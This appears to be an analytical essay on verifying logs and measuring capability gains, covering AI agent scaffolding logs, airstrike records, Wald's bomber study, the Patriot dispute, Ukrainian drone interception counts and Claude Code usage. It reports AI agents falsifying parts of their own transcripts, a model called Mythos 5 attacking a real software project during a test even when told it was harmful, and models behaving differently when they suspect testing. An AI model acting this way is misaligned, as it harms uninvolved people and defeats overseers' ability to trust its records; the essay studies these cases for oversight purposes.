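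An AI agent's scaffolding usually writes the log as well as running the tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, measured how much a second record helps in this setting. They examined 16 widely available frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then gave one framework a hash chain and made it write false logs in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the logs after the framework wrote them.

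Careful reading did not reliably detect altered logs. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs, one AI reader detected 49 percent of the changes. Another detected 85 percent but also wrongly flagged 42 percent of the unaltered logs. A panel of human readers detected 37 percent of the changes.

Dai and colleagues got far better results by keeping a second log outside the scaffolding. It recorded what passed between the scaffolding and the model, and what the scaffolding did to its environment. They then compared the two logs, counting anything missing from the scaffolding's log as an omission and anything found only in that log as an invention. On a fresh set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

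The comparison also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program, had left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs. It rejects certain replies from the model, such as those with several tool calls at once, and it had recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. An analyst who used these logs to count the model's attempts would get too low a number.

Agents can also interfere with their own logs. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though every instance they saw was small. A separate machine, or at least a separate program for which the logged system has no password, should therefore write the logs where that system cannot reach them.

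An inspector also has to look for gaps inside each log. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents, but the transcripts had gaps, so the investigators thought they had only a bit over 90 percent of the message board activity.

### Matching the log against observed strikes

In a war, the second record has to come mostly from people who saw the strikes or found what they left behind. Military Times' *The U.S. military's stats on deadly airstrikes are wrong* (2017) shows how much two records can differ. The US Air Force's public database listed 615 American airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2016, but the US command there gave the newspaper a total of 1,071. The missing 456, or 43 percent of the total, were strikes by Army helicopters and drones.

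The cause seems to have been bureaucratic. One official said that nobody was trying to hide the strikes and that the military had always counted them this way. A senior Army official did not consider an attack by a helicopter supporting ground troops an "airstrike". The total would have been wrong even if every entry in the database had a valid hash. An agreement to log all attacks therefore has to define an attack, including whether several aircraft hitting several targets together count as one.

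Observers can estimate how much a log leaves out even if they see only some of the strikes. Suppose the Terns' owner hands over a log of 200 strikes. The defenders have independently documented 80 Tern strikes, and they find 76 in the log. The log then seems to include about 95 percent of all strikes, which implies a true total of about 211 (200 ÷ 0.95), with about 11 missing from the log.

The estimate assumes that the defenders are as likely to document an unlogged strike as a logged one. If the owner leaves out strikes in remote areas, where the defenders also see less, the real number missing will be higher than estimated. Missing strikes matter more if they differ from the rest. An owner hiding autonomous attacks could leave out all 11 and still have a log that is 95 percent complete.

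The defenders should examine the four unmatched strikes one by one. Some may be in the log with the wrong time or place, and another kind of drone may have carried out others. In a similar case from Zhao's office example, a mail server recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contained only three. Because other people could use the account, the fourth email did not prove that the agent had hidden anything.

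The 124 logged strikes that the defenders did not document are weaker evidence, because most of them may have landed where nobody was looking. A logged strike becomes suspicious if the defenders were watching the recorded location at the recorded time and saw nothing. Altmann also proposes that the treaty body ask for the recordings of a swarm attack that seems to have needed more operators than the owner could plausibly have.

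## Measuring a change from uncontrolled use

A genuine and complete log of Tern flights doesn't by itself show whether the drone has improved. Commanders choose days and targets to suit the battle, not to test the drone, so the success rate will differ between spring and autumn even if the software hasn't changed.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Lin and colleagues describe how such comparisons go wrong in reports on self-driving cars. Their account implies that a comparison is valid only if the recorded event represents the ability in question, the analyst knows the exposure, the operating conditions match, and the record-keeping is consistent.

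California's disengagement reports have trouble with all four. A test driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble produces more disengagements than one who waits, so the count partly measures the driver. The reports do give mileage, but companies chose their own routes, so driving conditions and the number of chances to go wrong per mile varied. The reports also left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and California has since changed its reporting rules. If a company's rate fell from one year to another, its cars may have improved or it may have counted different things.

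The Tern's success rate depends on which sorties count as exposure. Suppose Terns hit trucks in 12 of 40 sorties, and 10 of the 40 had no truck to find. The success rate is 30 percent of all sorties but 40 percent of the sorties that tested whether the drone could recognise a truck. If more trucks are on the roads in autumn, the rate per sortie will rise even if the software is unchanged. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to settle the claim first, then decide what data it needs, preferably before deployment. If nobody recorded in spring whether a truck was in view, an analyst in autumn may be unable to find out.

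### How much could be chance

Suppose the four conditions hold, and Terns hit a truck in 12 of 40 sorties in spring and 22 of 40 in autumn. The rate has risen from 30 to 55 percent, or by 25 points. Some of this could be luck, because a drone with an unchanged ability will do better in some batches of 40 sorties than in others. The usual way to allow for luck is to calculate a 95 percent interval:

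difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here *p* is the success rate in each period and *n* is the number of sorties. With these numbers,

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/40) = 0.25 ± 0.21

The interval runs from about 4 to 46 points. If analysts calculated such intervals for many comparisons, about 95 percent of them would contain the true difference. The Tern has therefore probably improved, but the analyst can't tell whether the improvement is small or very large. In the earlier example, where Terns scored 40 hits in 200 sorties and then 90 in 300, the rise was only 10 points, but the interval is narrower, from about 2 to 18.

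The same reasoning shows how many sorties an analyst needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 80 percent, the number of sorties in each period must be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20)/0.10² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 provides the 80 percent chance of detection. Detecting a rise half as large, from 70 to 75 percent, takes about 1,250 sorties in each period. With only 40 sorties in each period, an analyst would detect the rise from 70 to 80 percent less than one time in five, so finding no improvement in a small sample is very weak evidence that there was none.

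These formulas assume the sorties are independent. Ten Terns that attack the same convoy in the same fog are closer to one test than ten. The formulas also assume the analyst chose the comparison in advance. Someone who compares spring and autumn separately for twenty units should expect about one "significant" change even if nothing has changed.

The interval formula doesn't work when there are no failures. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an upper limit on the failure rate, which is called the rule of three. After 40 sorties without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 7 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 300 sorties without a failure.

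Measuring the rate of rare accidents takes a very large number of miles. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. Lin and colleagues cite a similar conclusion, that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate differences in severe outcomes. Even if there had been no fatal crashes over the 7.14 million miles in the Waymo study, that record would have been compatible with a rate of 42 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

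### When failures go missing

A larger sample doesn't help if the records leave out failures. Suppose the Terns make 40 sorties in spring, with 12 hits and 28 misses, all logged by the owner. In autumn the results are the same, but half of the misses go unrecorded, perhaps because the drones lost contact and nobody entered those sorties. The autumn log has 12 hits and 14 misses, so the success rate seems to have risen from 30 to 46 percent even though the drone hasn't changed.

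With this few sorties, the 95 percent interval for the autumn rate runs from 27 to 65 percent, which is wide enough to include the true value. With ten times as many sorties and the same share of misses absent from the data, the interval would narrow to between 40 and 52 percent and would no longer include the true value.

An analyst who knows how many drones took off can put limits on the success rate even when some results are missing. If 40 drones flew in autumn and the logs record 12 hits and 14 misses, then 14 flights have no recorded result. The success rate was 30 percent if all 14 missed and 65 percent if all 14 hit. These limits are far apart, but they don't depend on any guess about the missing flights.

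The statistician Abraham Wald found a way to get much closer than this. Around 1943 he studied the vulnerability of American bombers for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. The military could count the holes only in bombers that came back. In the popular story, officers wanted to add armour where these planes had the most holes, and Wald told them to armour the engines, which had few. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no such advice in Wald's memoranda. But W. Allen Wallis, another member of the group, later confirmed that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had started from the fact that planes hit in vulnerable places were less likely to return.

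The Center for Naval Analyses published the memoranda as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). In one invented example, 400 planes set out and 359 return. Wald assumes that enemy fire downed all the missing planes, and that each hit is equally dangerous however many came before. If a plane survives any one hit with probability *q*, it survives two with probability *q*² and three with probability *q*³. So if 68 planes return with one hit, about 68/*q* must have received one. The correct value of *q* makes the planes add up to 400.

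| Hits received | Planes returned | Planes that must have been hit this often if *q* = 0.85 | Planes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 1 | 68 | 80 | 12 |
| 2 | 29 | 40 | 11 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| Total | 359 | 399 | 40 |

A survival rate of 80 percent would imply that 418 planes had set out, and 90 percent would imply 383, so 85 percent is about right. Wald works out how many hits the lost planes took without examining any of them. In other memoranda, he drops the assumption that every hit is equally dangerous and calculates upper and lower limits instead.

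He then compares parts of the plane. The engines make up 27 percent of the surface but have only 19 percent of the holes in returning planes. If bullets strike evenly over the surface, the missing engine hits must be on the planes that didn't return. A plane's chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.193/0.269 × 0.85, or 61 percent, so an engine hit downs it 39 percent of the time. A fuselage hit downs it 5 percent of the time.

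Wald did not take for granted that bullets strike a plane evenly. If no returning plane has a hole in some area, the enemy may never hit that area or every hit there may be fatal, and data from the returning planes cannot distinguish the two cases. He suggested firing dummy bullets to find out where they land. He also knew how many planes had set out, whereas an intelligence service that counts enemy drones as they arrive often has to estimate how many were launched.

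### The Patriot dispute

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used its Patriot missile against Iraqi Scud missiles, the first use of a ballistic missile defence in combat. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* reports the early claims of General Norman Schwarzkopf, 33 successes out of 33, and President Bush, 41 out of 42. The official estimate of the success rate fell from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992.

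*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, by Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), is the best review of the dispute. The American Physical Society had appointed the six of them to examine the technical arguments. They estimated that there were about 44 engagements, counting all the Patriots fired at one Scud as one engagement. The Army's claimed success rate of 59 percent would mean 26 successes and 18 failures.

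The Army had little data to support this. Patriot crews didn't routinely run recorders, apparently because they feared that the recorders would make the system malfunction. The control panel would register a kill even if a Patriot exploded at up to six times the distance at which it had a real chance of destroying a Scud. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer investigated about a third of the engagements, days or weeks afterwards, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. The Army nevertheless treated the absence of known ground damage as evidence of success.

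The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the claims twice. Its April 1992 testimony, *Operation Desert Storm*, found that the two main documents behind a claimed 70 percent success rate didn't support it. A September report with the same main title examined the engagements the Army was most confident about. GAO found strong evidence of success, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for only about 9 percent of engagements, or about four Scuds out of 44. For another 16 percent the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

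Strong evidence for four successes doesn't mean that the other 40 engagements failed. Evidence of failure came from Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT, who studied television footage of the interceptions. At the height of a typical first attempt, a Scud moved almost 70 metres between consecutive frames. Postol and Lewis took the first frame that showed a Patriot exploding and measured the distance between the explosion and the Scud. They called an attempt a clear miss only if this was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. The Scud might have moved up to one frame's distance since the explosion, which leaves a miss of at least two, or about 130 metres at that height. A Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres of a warhead to destroy it.

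By this test, 24 of 32 attempts were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud on the screen, so Postol and Lewis looked at what came out of the fireball and whether anything exploded on the ground. They also scored 12 Scuds with less complete footage. In all, they counted 28 failures in 29 engagements, and one that they couldn't score. Up to two of the engagements may be duplicates.

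Many experts rejected the method. The GAO report *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) lists their objections: television cameras record 30 frames a second, compared with 120 to 250 in missile tests; a single camera cannot measure the distance between two objects; and broadcasters may have spliced together footage of different engagements. GAO agreed that the videos couldn't show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit, but did no technical review of its own.

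Sullivan and colleagues accept that the cameras were crude but think they were good enough to show a miss of more than a hundred metres. They take more seriously two objections from the physicist Peter Zimmerman, who had suggested that the bright object in the videos might be a piece of the Scud's body and that the flashes on the ground might not be exploding warheads. But the object reached the ground in about ten seconds, as a warhead would, while an empty fuel tank would have taken 25 to 50. And the Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriots engaged, so the other intact warheads must have exploded when they landed.

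Another objection was that the Army fired about three Patriots at each Scud, so even a perfect defence would have produced two misses for every hit. This is correct, so the 24 clear misses are weak evidence of how many Scuds got through. Sullivan and colleagues therefore compared whole engagements. The Army's figures allow for 18 failures, but Postol and Lewis had counted 28 in only part of the war. Counting only the cases with a flash or extensive damage on the ground leaves 19 failures, which is still one too many even if every other Patriot engagement succeeded. The Army could resolve the contradiction only through its definition of success, which included two Scuds that a Patriot had supposedly deflected.

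If GAO's four successes and these 19 failures are all correct, the true success rate was between 4 and 25 out of 44, or between 9 and 57 percent. It was probably near the bottom of this range. Israeli investigators had examined the ground quickly after each attack, and Israel's former defence minister and its wartime chief of staff both said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. According to Time, the Army's revised claim for Israel was 40 percent, which would be about six interceptions.

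Sullivan and colleagues didn't measure the videos themselves, and one of the six, O'Dean Judd, had reservations about whether the bright object was the warhead. A Scud-by-Scud comparison might have settled the matter, but the Army kept its individual scores secret, and in 1994 the Defense Department turned down an offer of a joint study. The office that ran the Patriot programme had produced the Army's studies, with technical support from the manufacturer, Raytheon. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that such organisations should never be the only ones to assess their own weapon. They also suggested assigning technical staff to preserve data when new weapons are used in combat, because the operators will be too busy to do it.

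### Ukraine's interception counts

Ukraine's armed forces regularly publish figures on Russian drones, and the more useful ones include the number launched. UNN's *In November, air defense forces destroyed over 9.7 thousand enemy air targets* (2025) gives 2,939 Shahed-type drones destroyed in November 2025 but not the number launched. The figure for October 2026 was 4,859, about 65 percent higher, but Russia may just have been launching more drones.

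The table shows the main figures from autumn 2026.

| Period | Drones counted | Launched | Shot down or suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months to late October | Jet-powered Geran-4 | Not given | Nearly 60% |
| October | Jet-powered | Not given | 66% |
| October | Conventional Shahed types | Not given | 89% |
| 29 October to 4 November | Lancet and Molniya, near the front | 7,947 | 7,225 (91%) |
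| 22 to 28 November | Jet-powered | 1,126 | 871 (77%) |
| 22 to 28 November | Conventional Shahed types and decoys | Not given | 91% |
| Night to 29 November | Jet-powered | 93 | 55 (59%), with the attack still under way |

For jet-powered drones, the three-month average interception rate comes from UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*, the October rate from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), and the rate for the week in November from UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. October's total of 6,473 launches and the two separate rates imply that roughly 3,900 of the drones were jet-powered. Given that count, the rise from 66 to 77 percent is 11 points, give or take 3, if each interception is independent.

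The interceptions are clearly not independent. If the true rate were 77 percent every night, Ukraine should have stopped about 72 of the 93 jet-powered drones on the night to 29 November, and chance alone would seldom bring the number below 64. UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026) reports that it stopped 55, with several drones still in the air. Fog, a shortage of missiles or a heavier attack can affect every interception on the same night. A week of data may therefore be closer to seven observations than to 1,126, and the real uncertainty is much larger than 3 points. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones, but there is a severe shortage* (2026) reports that in late November President Zelenskyy put the rate at about 70 percent and gradually rising. An improvement since the summer seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

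The overall rates, 75 percent for October and 83 percent for the November week, are harder to compare because they cover different sets of drones. The October total includes only Shahed types, while the November one also includes Gerbera drones and Parody decoys.

The General Staff or the air force supplies the counts of both interceptions and launches, so the military is measuring its own performance, as the US Army did with the Patriot. Outsiders would need Russian launch records or their own radar data to check the totals. The category "shot down or suppressed" includes drones that jamming sent off course, and it could easily include some that broke down. In UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026), the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse puts the rate for conventional drones at 95 to 99 percent, above the official 89 to 91.

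Damage reports provide a rough check on the count of drones that got through. On the night of 28–29 November, 39 of 140 drones were neither shot down nor suppressed by morning, and the air force recorded strikes at 27 locations. On the night of 2 November, the numbers were 39 of 193 drones and 26 locations. These figures are compatible, since several drones can hit one place and some hit nothing. If there were regularly more places hit than drones that got through, something would be wrong with the count.

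The figures from near the front come from Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), which notes that they cover only seven days and don't show where the attacks happened or what stopped each drone. They also combine the Lancet, an attack drone that can cost about $68,000, with the Molniya, which costs about $1,500, so they are nearly useless for detecting a new ability in one version. Suppose 500 of the 7,947 drones were autonomous Molniyas, and new software reduced Ukraine's interception rate against them from 91 to 71 percent. Another 100 drones would get through, a large improvement for Russia, but the combined rate would fall by only about one point. To see the change, an analyst would need separate counts for Molniyas with and without a control antenna.

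Interception rates also depend on both sides. A Russian drone can improve while Ukraine stops more of them, if the defences improve faster.

### Reliability growth

Engineers who have a continuous record of failures can fit a curve to it instead of comparing two periods. They often use a power law. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that as a machine accumulated operating time and its builders fixed faults, its cumulative failure rate tended to fall along a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model for the US Army. The expected number of failures after *t* sorties, or hours or miles, is

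N(t) = λtᵝ

The parameter λ sets the scale, and β determines the trend. Failures occur at a constant rate if β is 1, become rarer if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

Suppose Terns have had 20 guidance failures after 100 sorties and 40 after 400. Four times as many sorties have produced twice as many failures, so β is 0.5 and λ is 2. The failure rate after t sorties is λβtᵝ⁻¹, which here equals 1/√t. It was 10 percent at sortie 100 and 5 percent at sortie 400, and if the trend continues it will be about 3.3 percent at sortie 900. The average over all 400 sorties is 10 percent, so an analyst who used it would overstate the current failure rate by a factor of two.

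The model suits gradual improvement through many small repairs. If the owner replaces the whole guidance program at sortie 200, analysing the two versions separately is better, because a smooth curve would blur the jump between them.

The model also assumes that test conditions, including how people record failures, stay the same. If the Tern never improves and fails in 20 percent of sorties, it will have about 20 failures after 100 sorties and 80 after 400, which gives a β of 1. If half the failures after sortie 100 go unrecorded, the log will contain only 50 by sortie 400, and β will be 0.66, a convincing but false sign of growth. Shorter flights or better weather would also reduce failures. Engineers on a test range can repeat the same flights in similar weather, but an analyst who fits one curve to front-line data across a change of season will credit the software with the effects of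 everything else that changed.

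## Separating a better system from other causes

If a Tern's success rate rises by more than luck or missing records can explain, its software may have improved, or something else may have changed between spring and autumn. The table lists the other common causes, for drones and for AI agents, with the records that would reveal each one.

| What changed | Why recorded success rises | Record that would reveal it |
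|---|---|---|
| Operators had more practice | They launch at better moments and from better positions | Duty rosters, flight hours and results for each pilot |
| Commanders chose easier targets | More of the trucks are parked or unguarded | Orders; the type and place of every target |
| Defences weakened | The drone meets fewer guns and jammers | The defenders' own deployment, ammunition and jamming records |
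| Intelligence improved | The drone starts its search closer to a truck | Reconnaissance flights; the age of each sighting at launch |
| The drone got new hardware | A sharper camera helps the old program | Part numbers in wrecks; factory records |
| An agent got more scaffolding | The same model has better tools | Version history of the tools; the list of tools in each transcript |
| Users trusted the system more | They hand it longer and harder work | Approval settings; how often people interrupt or take over |

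No single observer has all of these records. The defenders know where they moved their own guns, so they can check that explanation without information from the enemy, and it makes sense to start there.

New hardware and scaffolding are hard to classify because they make the whole system more capable. Whether the camera or the program improved matters for forecasting, even if it matters little to a gunner who has to stop a Tern. An army can copy a better program to every drone that has a suitable computer, but it has to fit a new camera to each drone individually.

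### When the targets change

Suppose Terns hit 20 percent of defended trucks and 60 percent of undefended ones in both spring and autumn. In spring, 80 of every 100 sorties go against defended trucks. Over the summer, commanders start sending Terns after supply convoys far from the guns, and by autumn only 20 of every 100 sorties go against defended trucks.

| Trucks | Spring sorties | Spring hits | Autumn sorties | Autumn hits |
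|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Undefended | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| All | 100 | 28 | 100 | 52 |

The overall success rate has risen from 28 to 52 percent, although the drone is the same. The 95 percent interval for the increase runs from about 11 to 37 points. It is well above zero because hits did become more frequent, so it doesn't help distinguish a better drone from other causes.

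To correct for the change, the analyst works out the success rate for each type of target in autumn, then asks what the total would have been with the spring targets:

0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 60% = 28%

This equals the spring rate, so the whole rise came from the targets.

The same calculation can reveal a small real gain. If Terns in autumn hit 25 percent of defended trucks and 65 percent of undefended ones, their overall rate would be 57 percent, 29 points higher than in spring. With spring's mix of targets, the rate would be 33 percent, so the drone itself would have improved by only 5 points. If the autumn rates were instead 15 and 55 percent, the drone would be worse than in spring against both kinds of truck, but its overall rate would rise from 28 to 47 percent.

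The correction depends on precise, consistent categories. "Defended", for example, might mean one machine gun in spring and a radar-guided battery in autumn. The labels also need to date from before the attack, because an analyst who sees a burning truck may conclude that nobody was defending it.

The new software may itself have caused the change in targets. Perhaps Terns began to attack distant convoys because better navigation let them fly that far without getting lost. Correcting for that change would then remove the gain the analyst was looking for. The analyst therefore has to find out why the targets changed, and the best evidence is probably in the commanders' orders. If older Terns could have reached the same convoys but nobody had sent them, the correction is appropriate.

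### Comparing across an update, and between units

The analyst can correct only for causes that somebody recorded. Another approach is to compare cases in which most of the other causes are the same.

If the owner installed a new program on 1 September, the analyst can compare the weeks before that date with the weeks after. Pilots, weather and enemy tactics usually change less in a few weeks than between seasons. The analyst needs results for each week, because the averages before and after can hide a trend that began earlier. Suppose the weekly success rates were 20, 22, 24 and 26 percent before the update, and 28, 30, 32 and 34 percent after it. The rate was already climbing by two points a week, so that trend alone could explain why the average rose from 23 to 31 percent. A jump from 26 to 36 percent in the first week of September would be much better evidence that the program helped.

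Comparing results before and after an update fails if something else happened at the same time, such as the start of an offensive. It also works poorly if the update took two months to reach all the drones, because there is no single date when results should jump. Owners also tend to update a weapon after a period of poor results, when results would probably have recovered anyway.

Comparing units with and without the update can separate its effect from events that affect all units. Suppose units with the update rose from 25 to 45 percent, while units without it rose from 20 to 32 percent over the same months. The second group's 12-point rise must have come from something other than the update, such as better weather or weaker defences. Subtracting it from the first group's 20-point rise leaves 8 points to attribute to the update.

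The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without the update. But an army may well give new equipment to its best crews, who learn faster and would have improved more anyway. The defenders can also distort the comparison by moving guns towards the units that have started to hurt them, which makes the update look less useful than it is.

An owner can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which drones get the new program first. This has little downside if the army can't update every drone at once. Outsiders can't control which drones get the program. They may learn from a drone's wreckage which version it had, but they still need to know how many drones of each version flew.

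### Replaying a recorded case

In a controlled replay, the analyst runs the old and new versions on the same recorded situation. For example, running both on spring camera footage from the Terns would show whether the autumn program recognises more trucks when the weather, the defences and the trucks are identical.

The footage shows only what the spring drone's camera saw, though. If the autumn program would have turned left where the spring drone turned right, there is no footage of the route it would have taken. Replaying a whole flight therefore requires a simulator to generate the missing views, and the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

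The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a replay of this kind in October 2026. In July, it had been testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

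Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had attacked because it lacked information. When an AI agent works for a long time, its scaffolding periodically condenses the history into a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program, with no internet access, simulated the replies to its commands, so nothing it did could cause harm. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

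After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But the edits didn't reduce how often it attacked, and with all 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Because they had changed only the summary, they could conclude that a lack of information did not explain the attack.

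Comparing models was harder. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would say that the attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. Järviniemi and colleagues think the difference may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. They left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. When a new version does better than the old one in a replay, the cause can therefore be better behaviour or a better ability to notice replays.

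Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these runs, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models. The 83 percent doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would attack in most tests, because most of the original runs, which started from the beginning, may never have reached that point. The other models also had to continue from a history that Mythos 5 had created, and they might not have got into that position themselves.

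Both teams studied what models tend to do. The same design could measure ability, but the simulator would have to be much more accurate. If it lets a badly written attack succeed, every model will look capable. A working copy of the target is more reliable for measuring ability than a program that invents replies.

### Longer turns in Claude Code

Trust can change a usage record a great deal, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates. The company measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked on each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

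Anthropic had released better models, but it doubted that they fully explained the longer turns. If ability alone determined how long turns lasted, turn length should have jumped with each release, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic suggested that experienced users had come to trust the agent and were giving it more ambitious work, while the product around the model kept improving. The user base was also growing quickly. A better model could even shorten turns by finishing the same work faster.

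The smooth rise is good evidence against a simple link between releases and longer turns, but it doesn't rule out a large contribution from better models. Users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. If some try it on long tasks in the first week and others only in the sixth, a sudden gain in ability will produce a gradual rise in use.

Other records support the explanation based on trust. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Someone who treated interruptions like a self-driving car's disengagements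 might wrongly conclude that the agent had become less reliable.

The length of the longest turns depends especially on who is using the product. In an invented example, only expert users have turns longer than 45 minutes, and 2 percent of their turns are that long. If experts account for 2.5 percent of all turns, one turn in 2,000 exceeds 45 minutes. If their share rises to 5 percent, one in 1,000 does, and the 99.9th percentile reaches 45 minutes without any change in the model or in what each expert does. The median would hardly move, and in the real data it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout.

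The same arithmetic may help explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks the newcomers may have changed the mix. It also suggests that people worked on hobby projects over the holidays and then returned to more narrowly defined work. We would not read the decline as evidence that the models had got worse, so we should be equally cautious about reading the earlier rise as evidence that they had improved.

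Better evidence of improvement comes from the use of the agent by Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Looking only at the hardest tasks roughly corrects for target type. But Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded, and by December the staff had four more months of practice.

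Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model might do five hours of human work in half an hour. An overhang seems likely, but we can't infer its size from the gap between these figures.

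An overhang makes it hard to date a capability gain from usage records. If users take months to trust a new ability, the ability will appear in the records months after it arrived. The records can also show rapid growth while the model has hardly changed. The same could happen with the Tern if commanders had a working search program in March but didn't let drones hunt alone until September.

### North Korea's missiles

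According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine sees marked improvement in accuracy of Russia's North Korean missiles* (2025), the North Korean ballistic missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine since late December 2024 were landing within 50 to 100 metres of their targets. Earlier in the war they had missed by 1 to 3 kilometres. Explaining the change poses the same problem as with the Tern, although these are not AI weapons.

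The claim came from an unnamed Ukrainian military source, who said that all of the more than 20 missiles that had hit Ukraine in recent weeks were markedly more precise. An unnamed senior government official confirmed it. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea’s increasingly accurate missiles raise concerns* (2025) compares this with a February 2024 statement by Ukraine's prosecutor general that only 2 of the first 24 had been "relatively accurate". Luck can't explain such a difference, because even if half the missiles had been accurate all along, the chance of 20 accurate ones in a row would be about one in a million.

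The distances are less certain, because the Ukrainians measured them from a presumed target. If analysts assume that a missile was aimed at the important object nearest its crater, every missile will look fairly accurate, especially where there are many such objects. If they are scattered at random with *d* of them per square kilometre, the average distance to the nearest is 1/(2√*d*) kilometres. An average of 75 metres would require about 44 possible targets per square kilometre, which is conceivable on a crowded airbase or in an industrial district, but not in open country. The same bias should have made the earlier missiles look accurate too, unless Russia had since switched to more crowded areas. The source wouldn't say what the targets were or when the attacks happened, so outsiders can't check.

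The missiles probably did become much more accurate, but nobody has established why. Investigators had found no change in the design, though they had very little debris to examine. The military source suggested better navigation or a new steering mechanism. Yang Uk, a weapons expert at the Asan Institute in Seoul, said Russia might have supplied guidance parts or given the launch crews better information about their targets, and that North Korean scientists might have learned from the war. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, doubted experience alone could explain the improvement. It thought Russia was probably providing better navigation systems, a more stable flight path and changes to the airframe.

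Learning from combat could plausibly explain the improvement. Joe Byrne of the British think tank RUSI had said a year earlier, in Reuters' *Ukrainian data casts doubt on precision of N.Korea missiles fired by Russia* (2024), that results from real use would help North Korea make its missiles more accurate. But the improvement came suddenly, after months of poor results, which fits a new component or production batch better than crews slowly becoming more skilled.

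Better targeting information could also improve accuracy overnight, but it is a weaker explanation. A missile aimed at a military unit that has moved may miss by two kilometres even if it works correctly. A factory doesn't move, so bad information would rarely cause a missile to miss it by that much.

Ukraine could test this with records of the Iskander-M, a similar Russian missile. If Iskanders became more accurate in the same weeks, the cause would likely be something that affects both missiles, such as better targeting information or weaker Ukrainian jamming. If only the North Korean missiles improved, the cause would probably be the missile itself or the crews trained to use it.

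### Hit rates with AI guidance

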